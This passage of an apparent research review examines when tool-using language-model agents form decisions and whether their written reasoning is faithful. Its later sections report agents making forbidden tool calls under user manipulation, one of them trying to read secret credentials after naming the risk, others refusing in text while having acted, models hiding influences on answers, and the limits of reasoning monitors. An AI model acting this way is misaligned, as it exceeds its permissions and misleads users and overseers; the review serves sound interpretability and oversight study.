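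Steering the model away from a tool call produced equally weak arguments. When asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called a search tool at once. With steering, its reasoning was nearly three times as long and included the concern that the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as an example and the user had not named a state. It ended by asking for more details.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into six categories. They agreed on the category of 161 induced calls. In 108 of these, the main change was that the model invented facts, parameter values or wishes of the user. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle, such as an unsuitable tool, and then dismissed it on weak grounds. However, the model had originally seen no reason to call a tool in these cases, so there were few good arguments for a call. The counts show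 that a model will write poor reasons for an action forced on it, but not how often it does this for its own choices.

The steering test is also weak evidence about when the action is chosen. Esakkiraja and colleagues added the vector while the model read the prompt and again at every token it wrote. A changed decision could therefore come from the vector's effect on the reasoning or the final choice, rather than on the state before the reasoning began. This makes their most striking comparison hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B made 62% of the calls the vector was meant to induce with thinking on, and 29% with it off. The gap is about five standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. Reasoning may have amplified an early leaning, with each sentence in favour of a call making the next more likely to agree. But the gap could also arise because thinking gave the vector hundreds of extra tokens to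 act on.

The strength of the push is also unclear. With the formula as printed, α = 1 would move the average no-call state to the average call state, and α = 12 would move it twelve times as far. The model would be unlikely to still write readable text after such a large push, so the team may have rescaled the vector first.

Where steering changed the model's decision, the original, unsteered reasoning was longer on average than where it didn't. This held in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, though in one the difference was tiny. When Qwen3-4B was steered toward calling a tool on When2Call, for example, its original reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the cases that changed and 158 in those that didn't. If models reason longer when a decision is close, steering mostly changed decisions that the model had not firmly made. But longer reasoning also means more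 steered tokens, which could also explain the pattern.

### What an early signal can mean

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that models can encode their choice before they deliberate, but their probe results also fit a less interesting explanation.

If a user asks about the weather and the list of tools includes a weather service, anyone who reads the prompt can predict a tool call. A probe that detects this match will score well whether or not the model has made a choice. The prediction is even easier when the list of tools is empty, as in some When2Call cases. In the BFCL set, a probe could do well by recognising which of the two parts a request came from. The team did not report a baseline classifier trained on the prompt text alone, which would have shown how much the activations added.

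Even if the model leans toward an action before it reasons, the reasoning could still change the choice. Someone who usually orders the same dish is easy to predict, but may still read the menu and pick another. A commitment would hold up against reasons to act differently, and the study includes no test in which the reasoning turned up such a reason.

Even if the early and final readings agree in 80% of cases, reasoning could still matter in the other 20%. Some of these disagreements are probably errors by the early probe, but in others the model may have changed its choice while reasoning, and those cases could account for all of the benefit of thinking. When Ye and colleagues tested agents on seven kinds of rule, thinking typically raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points, far less than the 20% of cases where the readings disagree. To find out whether reasoning improves the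 choice, researchers would have to count how often the new choice was better in the cases where the choice changed.

The study also covers only the choice between calling a tool and not calling one. An agent that has already decided to call a tool still has to pick which one and fill in its arguments, and wrong arguments were among the most common failures that Yao and colleagues found in τ-bench.

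### A decision that forms late

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found the opposite pattern in a different choice. Their assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak if, for example, the group has accepted a wrong deadline. Speaking is the right choice in about 13% of the data, which consists of synthetic conversations.

The study probed Qwen3-8B with thinking on and no training for this task, and also fine-tuned a copy to give the one-token answer directly, with thinking off. The table shows how well each reading predicted the choice.

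| What the classifier read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |
| Fine-tuned copy, activations before its direct answer | 0.997 |

Before the reasoning began, the activations predicted the choice barely better than the words of the prompt did. This was still true three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and the choice became easy to predict from the activations only at the end.

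Mendi and Bent took three precautions that make this result more convincing than a probe score alone. They chose the layer without looking at the test cases, compared the probe with others trained on shuffled labels, and probed within one kind of conversation at a time. The last precaution matters because many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, while the moments for speaking came from scenarios written for the purpose. On the mixed set, a probe could score well by telling the two sources apart, which made the early signal look stronger than it was. The BFCL set also has two parts, so a probe could score well on it in the same way.

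The jump at the end is harder to interpret because the model has usually written its conclusion by then, and the probe may just be detecting that conclusion. The timeline is also based on only 196 cases and four positions within the reasoning. When the pair used complete conversations instead of three-line extracts, they found a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, though it was much weaker than the signal at the end.

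A second probe used the model's internal state to predict which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Before the reasoning, its accuracy was about 51%, compared with 20% for guessing and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to 34%. So the model seems to identify the kind of help needed as soon as it has read the conversation, and to work out during the reasoning whether to speak. The file-lock models showed a similar gap without reasoning, when they moved the file despite having "locked" in the prompt.

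The prompt can also largely determine the choice even when the choice can't be read before the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent trained the model with reinforcement learning, they sampled eight attempts at each prompt. In about 15 of every 16 groups, all the attempts earned the same reward, which generally means they ended in the same choice. With those sampling settings, the prompt largely determined the outcome, although the model still had to work it out. With more randomness and sixteen attempts per prompt, the rewards matched in only about 3 of every 16 groups.

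### Cutting the reasoning short

A probe can't show whether the choice depends on the reasoning, so Mendi and Bent also altered the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the choices, and replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%.

Neither number isolates the effect of the reasoning's content, because disrupting the reasoning also pushes Qwen3-8B back towards its tendency to speak. With thinking off and no fine-tuning, the model speaks at almost every opportunity, including 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, and nearly all of the changed choices were from silence to speaking. The difference between the two numbers is more informative, because both versions disrupt the format. The share of changed choices was 12.6 percentage points lower with the first half of the real reasoning in place than with filler, so the content had a modest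 effect. A modest effect makes sense if the model usually commits to a choice only near the end of its reasoning, because the first half would not yet contain the decision.

Fine-tuning changed when the choice formed, but reinforcement learning with thinking on did not. The fine-tuned copy had to answer in its first token, so its choice was readable before that token, as expected. It also decided better than the reasoning model, scoring 0.620 compared with 0.536 on macro-F1, which weights speaking and silence equally, so an early decision is not necessarily a careless one. For reinforcement learning, Mendi and Bent tried one reward for correct choices and another that added a bonus for depending on the reasoning. With both rewards, the choice still became readable only after the reasoning.

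### Inside a single choice

With thinking off, a model has to choose its action before it writes anything, and researchers can follow that choice from layer to layer. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*. They wrote pairs of programming requests that differed only in the verb. The model called a file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept only the pairs in which changing the verb changed the model's choice.

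They used 300 pairs to calculate a tool-call direction and 200 others to test it. Unlike Esakkiraja and colleagues, they changed only one activation, adding the average difference between the two groups once in layer 24 at the last token of the prompt. Adding this vector made the model call the tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests. The vector was less reliable on recorded τ²-Bench conversations, where it induced calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have written text and suppressed 36.7% of the calls it would have made. Random vectors of the same size changed at most 1.5%.

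The most useful result for interpreting probes is that a probe could tell the two types of request apart with a score above 0.9 from layer 1, although the state that controls the call formed mainly in layers 20 to 23. In the layers between, a probe would have predicted the choice very well before that state had formed, because it was detecting the verb in the request.

The verb in the request doesn't by itself determine whether the model calls a tool, either. When the user asked for a "review" and the only available tool wrote files, the model called the tool 4% of the time. When the tool submitted reviews instead, the model called it every time. The later layers have to combine the request with the available tools, and only the result of that computation should be called a decision.

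These findings don't carry over directly to a model that reasons first. With thinking off, the model must choose between a tool call and text at the last token of the prompt, but with thinking on, it writes its reasoning next and doesn't have to choose yet. Esakkiraja and colleagues found their best probes in the middle and later layers, where a real leaning toward one action could have formed, but we can't tell from a probe score alone whether the probe is detecting that leaning or a processed summary of the request. A much better test would be to change one activation before the reasoning, as Gong and colleagues did, and then let the model think without further intervention.

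### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Another approach is to make the model act before it reasons and see how this affects its performance. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with models that turn camera images into driving decisions, using data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. They trained one version to reason and then choose a direction, and another to choose and then explain, but did not probe activations.

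The version that chose first had an F1 score of 74.5%, compared with 72.1% for the version that reasoned first. A version trained without any reasoning scored 73.5%, so the model could evidently find the direction from the images alone. The team also trained one model on an equal mix of both orders, which allows a comparison with the same weights. It scored 74.0% when it chose first and 71.7% when it reasoned first.

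The written reasoning affected the model's choices. When the researchers gave the reason-first model a fixed text that didn't match the scene, its score fell to 11.8%. When they kept its own reasoning but randomly reversed the direction words, its score fell to 16.8%. The model had enough information to choose correctly without reasoning, but it still followed the text when there was one. A model can therefore have an early signal in its activations and still be strongly influenced by its written reasoning.

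How much the action relied on the text depended on training. Lin and colleagues measured this as

c_r = log p(d | v, p, r) − log p(d | v, p, r̃)

where d is the correct decision, v the images, p the instructions, r the reasoning and r̃ padding of the same length. For the model trained only to reason first, c_r averaged 1.81, so the reasoning made the correct direction about six times as likely. For the model trained on both orders, it averaged 0.31, a factor of about 1.4. Having practised choosing without the text, the model leaned on it much less.

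c_r also depended on the task. It was only 0.09 when the reason-first model had to draw a path to a target instead of naming a direction. The mismatched text increased the model's average error from 1.83 metres to 2.00. The model can copy a direction such as "left" from the reasoning, but it has to work out a list of coordinates from the images.

Early in training, when the model was weaker, reasoning before choosing a direction raised its navigation score from 63.7% to 68.9%. At both later stages, it lowered the score by more than a point. The driving data are private, so nobody outside the company can repeat these tests. The task also differs from one that needs a chain of lookups, since the model only chooses a direction from an image. Still, the pattern fits the idea that written reasoning helps with choices the model can't yet make in one step.

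### What could reconcile the results

The choice of model is unlikely to explain why the two probe studies disagree, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family and both can reason before they act.

The choices differ far more. The prompt almost determines whether a volume control can play a song, and a model can often produce the answer in one pass. To decide whether to interrupt a group, the model must detect a problem and then assess whether it is worth mentioning. In Mendi and Bent's task, the choice was also barely predictable from the prompt's wording.

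Practice probably matters too. Developers train models like Qwen3 to call tools, so these models have practice deciding whether to call one. Qwen3-8B had not been trained in this way to decide when to speak, and without thinking it spoke nearly every time. After fine-tuning on that choice, it could decide immediately. The driving models also went from needing the reasoning to doing better without it as their training progressed.

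Different controls may also explain part of the disagreement. Mendi and Bent subtracted what could be predicted from the wording, and little early signal remained. Nobody knows how much of the 0.90 to 0.95 in the tool-call study would remain after the same subtraction, but running both tasks on one model with the same baselines would show this.

An agent faces both kinds of choice. When a customer gives a reservation number, the obvious next step is to look it up, and the agent has probably chosen that call before it writes any reasoning. If the lookup returns a basic-economy ticket bought 21 hours ago, the agent has to combine two rules with two facts, and it may well make its choice while writing the reasoning. None of these four studies probed a model's reasoning between tool calls, where the second kind of choice usually comes up.

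## Does the written reasoning match what the agent does?

Researchers call a reasoning trace "faithful" in two senses, and a trace can be faithful in either sense without the other. The first is causal dependence, which means that changing the trace changes the action. The second is honest reporting, which means that the trace lists the factors that influenced the action.

Suppose an airline customer threatens to post a bad review unless the agent refunds a ticket. The agent writes several arguments for treating the ticket as refundable, then issues the refund. If someone replaced these arguments with the rule against refunds, the agent would refuse, so its action depends on the written reasoning. But the agent looked for these arguments only because of the threat, which doesn't appear anywhere in that reasoning.

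A trace can accurately state the reason for an action even when a probe can predict that action before the reasoning starts. For example, when a customer asks to change a basic-economy ticket, the agent may write that the policy forbids changes to this class of ticket, and refuse. The ticket class is the reason for the refusal, but the model might have refused even if someone had deleted the trace, because the lookup result was enough to determine the decision.

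Dependence and honesty need different tests. Researchers test dependence by changing the written reasoning and seeing whether the agent's action changes. They test honesty by adding a known influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

### Changing the examples in the prompt

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) was an early attempt to find out whether the content of thoughts matters. Its experiments used AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent moves around a house and carries out six kinds of task, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. A ReAct prompt for this game contains two solved examples that include thoughts about which object to find and what to do next.

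The team changed only these examples. In one version, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. In another, the examples showed failed actions instead of guidance on the next step. They also tried moving all the thoughts to the start of each example, and using examples from a different kind of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

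| Model | Original | Stock phrase | Failed actions | Thoughts at the start | Examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 46.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.7 | 41.0 | 47.0 | 61.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 6.6 |

The three OpenAI models scored about the same as before or better with the stock phrase. Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains ReAct's success, and that the model mostly imitates examples that resemble its task. The results in the last column strongly support the point about resemblance.

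Claude's result doesn't fit the conclusion about content. With the stock phrase, Claude solved 16 fewer of its 60 tasks, a drop of about three standard errors in an unpaired comparison. With the same phrase, no OpenAI model's score changed by as much as two standard errors, so the clearest effect of removing the content was a large loss.

The experiment also can't show whether an agent's actions depend on its own reasoning, because the team changed the examples the model imitated, not the thoughts it wrote during the task. An agent shown empty thoughts could still have written useful ones, or written empty ones and acted well anyway, and the success rates don't distinguish these cases. A direct test keeps the prompt fixed and alters the agent's own thought just before it acts, as Mouseli and Moayedi did in the file-lock study.

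These models also often failed to turn a thought into a valid action. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct took an invalid next action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time. None of the four models had built-in reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about current agents.

### Changing the agent's own reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested whether the moves of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b depend on its written reasoning. The agent had to cross a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision and forced the model to choose a move, its choice followed the inserted text. This agrees with the swap test in the file-lock study. Editing the model's activations during the reasoning gave much less control over the move than inserting text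 did.

Some parts of a trace matter more than others. Okcu and colleagues interrupted 1,276 decisions at many points, forced the model to choose among the four moves, and recorded which it preferred. The preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

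In 753 of these decisions, the reasoning explicitly stated the chosen move. The preference had almost always settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens, so someone who waits for the statement will see the decision late. However, the researchers could only identify the settling point in hindsight. In the last tenth of the reasoning, the preferred move still changed at 1.9% of the points they tested, so later text sometimes mattered.

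Reasoning also made the agent's moves more consistent with the information it had. The researchers used the model's activations to estimate where it "believed" it was, and its past choices to infer how much it valued each position. They then calculated how far each move's expected value fell below that of the best move, given the estimated position. The average shortfall dropped from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after reasoning. The estimate of its position became less precise during reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain the improvement.

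A test that measures only the final action can miss weaker effects of the reasoning. In the file-lock study, reversing the lock statements in the reasoning almost never changed whether the model moved the file, but Mouseli and Moayedi found that it did make the forbidden move more likely when the file was locked. For Qwen3-8B, this shift was 28% as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the effect of swapping the whole thought. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 23% as large.

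A model may use its reasoning and still give the same answer after part of that reasoning is changed. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning on factual and mathematical questions, then let the model continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of 30 audited traces, which Khanzadeh took as a sign that the written reasoning did not produce the answer. However, GPT-4o wrote the remaining steps after the edit, and Khanzadeh observed that it often identified the contradiction and returned to its usual answer. In those cases, the later reasoning may have helped restore that answer.

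The study is also weak evidence because it describes no tool calls, and its separate rates of 92%, 96% and 20% for general knowledge, science and maths can't all come from 30 traces. The much lower rate in maths is plausible, though, since a model can recall a well-known fact without reasoning but often has to work out a calculation.

### From the reasoning to the decision

An agent's action can depend on its stated decision even when that decision doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested the step from reasoning to decision and the step from decision to action separately, in agents that play Texas Hold'em poker. In one set-up, the agent reasoned step by step, wrote its decision on a labelled line, and then gave its move (fold, check, call or raise) in a format the game program could read, which resembles a simple tool call.

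Wang used two programs to identify the stated decision, then compared it with the move. One program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The other read the labelled line. The table shows how often the stated decision and the move differed.

| Model | Decision read from free text | Decision read from the labelled line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
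| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% |

With the free-text method, the measured mismatch was about 38 times as high for Haiku and about 12 times as high for Flash-Lite. Most of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the method. A player who writes "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and a phrase search can pick the wrong one. The search also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's.

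The low rates show that these agents carry out their stated decisions, but not that the decisions follow from the reasoning. Carrying out a decision is easy here, because the agent writes its move right after the labelled decision and only has to repeat it.

To test that, Wang had Haiku write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the pot after the call), the rule it should follow and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku wrote 0.42 for its chance of winning and 0.167 for the pot odds. Under the rule it had just copied out, it should have raised, but it called and explained that its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents.

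Haiku contradicted its own rule in 218 (11.3%) of the 1,928 responses that contained all the required lines. These errors were about a third of the 653 departures from the reference move that Wang could classify. In the others, Haiku had misjudged its chance of winning or faced a close decision. DeepSeek-Reasoner contradicted its own rule in only 3.1% of complete responses.

All but one of Haiku's 218 errors were on the cautious side, usually a call or a fold where the rule required a raise. If Haiku had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have made more errors in the other direction. When Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand, the error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8% in a new run.

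The rule is crude, and calling with a weak hand against several opponents may well be better poker, so Haiku's departure from it could have had a sensible reason. But the written rule and numbers didn't determine the decision, and someone who checked only whether the move matched the labelled line would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Risks named and then ignored

An agent can also recognise a danger in its reasoning and go ahead anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as agents in fields such as medicine, finance and law. The agents had simulated tools that could reach protected data, and the user tried to make them misuse these tools, for example by telling them to act as an "evil confidant". A program recorded every forbidden tool call.

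The pair then used a keyword classifier to sort 4,972 traces that contained forbidden calls. It labelled 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 traces (87%) as acknowledging the risk before acting. Claude made forbidden calls in about one in six attempts to misuse it, so this pattern occurred in roughly 15% of all attempts. GPT-5.2's most common pattern, in 432 of 900 traces, was to make the forbidden call while giving a refusal or disclaimer in the visible text. DeepSeek V3.2 most often complied with no sign of resistance.

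In one published trace, Claude was managing a company's servers. It identified the user's prompt as an attempt to bypass its safety guidelines and listed things it should not do. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which could determine whether the user had permission, and tried to read four secret credentials. The controls did block the calls in that run. Claude had some basis for its assumption, because its instructions covered what to do if a tool call was denied.

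This trace may be faithful in both senses. Claude mentions the risk and gives a reason for proceeding, and its calls follow from that reason. Claude's judgement was at fault, much as Haiku's was in the poker game. Because the trace included the risk, a person who read it before the calls ran could have stopped them.

The 87% is only a rough estimate, because nobody measured how often the keyword classifier was wrong. It classified 629 of 636 legal traces as acknowledged risk. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality", which are common in legal work, may have triggered it. Text patterns can also miss real cases. A stricter signal that the pair designed from ten fixed patterns would have missed the credentials trace, because Claude expressed the risk in other words. They report no rate for this signal.

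An agent's message to the user can match its actions even less reliably. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final message 266 times, and in 211 of those cases it had also made a forbidden call. In some of these cases, the agent may have fetched the data and then declined to share it, which is a less serious failure but still misleads the user about what happened.

### Influences the reasoning leaves out

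To test whether a model reports its reasoning honestly, researchers often plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Cartagena and Teixeira, models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

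Two studies from 2026 found much higher rates in open-weight models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Words related to the hint appeared in 87.8% of the reasoning traces but only 32.8% of the final answers. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in more than half of the cases, and only in its answer in 0.5%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a more extreme version of the same pattern. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them in 97.8% of its traces and 5.3% of its answers.

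The studies used different models, hints and ways of counting, so the rise from under 20% to nearly 90% doesn't show that models have become more honest. The way of counting alone can make a large difference. In *Lie to Me*, one method rated 82.6% of the traces as faithful, while a language model judging the same behaviour rated 69.7% as faithful. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A search for related words will also count a trace that repeats the hint without mentioning that it affected the answer.

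Models also say little about such influences when asked directly. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted into their reasoning a false reason to leave out an expected name. Some reasons were extreme, such as that the model must avoid Einstein because it hated humans. Others were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing.

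| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time. Their answers therefore depended heavily on the reasoning, but the models usually gave a different explanation afterwards, such as wanting to include a wider range of fields.

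The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up answers, which equals the total number of runs with an inserted reason. That total includes runs in which the model listed the item anyway and so had no omission to explain. If none of those runs counted as disclosures, DeepSeek-R1 revealed the plausible reason in about 63% of the runs where it left the item out. The corrected figure for the extreme reason is still only 7%.

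The false reasons were plainly visible to anyone who could read the trace, but the later answer omitted them. An agent's explanation to a customer therefore shouldn't be treated as a substitute for the trace.

### Cues that arrive through a tool

The usual hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the user asked about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model received information about the user's political leanings either in the message or in a tool result. The information was either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from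 which the model had to infer the preference.

The researchers counted a trace as honest only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. A trace that mentioned the preference but recorded no such decision did not count. From this they calculated

unreported adoption = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that took the user's preferred side and R is the share of those answers whose reasoning stated the intention to tailor.

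Unreported adoption was higher for tool results than for user messages in all 15 models. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 21 points in Qwen 3.5-27B. The cue was worded identically in both places, so its wording can't explain the gap. Raw material also led to more unreported adoption than direct summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

The stricter definition helps explain why GPT-OSS does badly here after scoring 93% in *Lie to Me*. A model can mention a piece of information almost every time without writing that it has decided to act on it. Knowing the decision is often more useful to someone overseeing an agent.

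Gema and colleagues then tried to close the gap with instructions. When they told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the gap narrowed in seven and widened in four. In some of the seven, mainly the Qwen models, the gap narrowed because the models became less honest in their reasoning about user messages. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Greater reasoning effort reduced unreported adoption in both GPT-OSS models but not in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

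This test shows only a limited amount about agents. The researchers wrote the tool call, so the model only had to continue after the result, and it produced an answer instead of a further action. Each issue also has just two sides, so some answers would have matched the user's preference by chance. To reduce this problem, the researchers used only cases where the same model had taken no firm position without the cue. They did not change the reasoning, so the test measures whether the reasoning is honest, not whether the answer depends on it.

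### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

Companies could have a second model read an agent's reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour. Researchers call reasoning monitorable to the extent that it makes this possible. Gema and colleagues tested monitorability by having GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, judge how much an answer was shaped to the user's preference. It read some transcripts with the reasoning and some without.

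With the reasoning included, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but far from reliable. It did almost as well with only the conversation and the answer. Adding the reasoning raised its AUROC by 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, and by an amount too small to distinguish from zero when the cue came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the reasoning in every condition, so how much the reasoning helps also depends on how much the monitor can work out without it.

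OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its then-newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Outside researchers can't easily check this without the raw reasoning, which is also why Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment. The detailed 2026 results on hints and tool cues therefore come from open-weight models and may not apply to GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models.

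### Think-tool text and built-in reasoning

The planted-hint studies compared built-in reasoning with final answers. Neither they nor Gema and colleagues tested text written in a think tool, which could resemble either. It is ordinary output, like an answer, but it comes before the action and the customer doesn't see it, as with built-in reasoning. If models leave out hints because they have learned what a finished answer should look like, they might mention hints in a think-tool call nearly as often as in built-in reasoning. If they leave hints out of any text they have learned to treat as output, they would mention them much less often there.

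A direct test would give one model the same hints in two set-ups, one with built-in reasoning and one with only a think tool, and compare how often its written reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its action. Both set-ups would need the same instructions, because telling the agent to list every relevant fact could by itself make it mention more hints.

Tools can also make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) examined tasks in which a model first writes an intermediate structure, such as a completed marking rubric, and then derives the answer from it. When researchers changed the structure, models did not always follow the changed version. This problem almost disappeared across eight models and four datasets when the model instead passed the structure to a tool that computed the final result, though the smaller models sometimes failed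 to write a correct tool call.

The improvement came from handing the last step to a program, which computes its result from its input. A think tool has no such program, so the model's actions may not follow from what it wrote. An airline could similarly make refund decisions depend on the written facts by having the agent enter the ticket class and booking time in a form and letting ordinary code apply the refund policy. The agent could still enter those facts wrongly.
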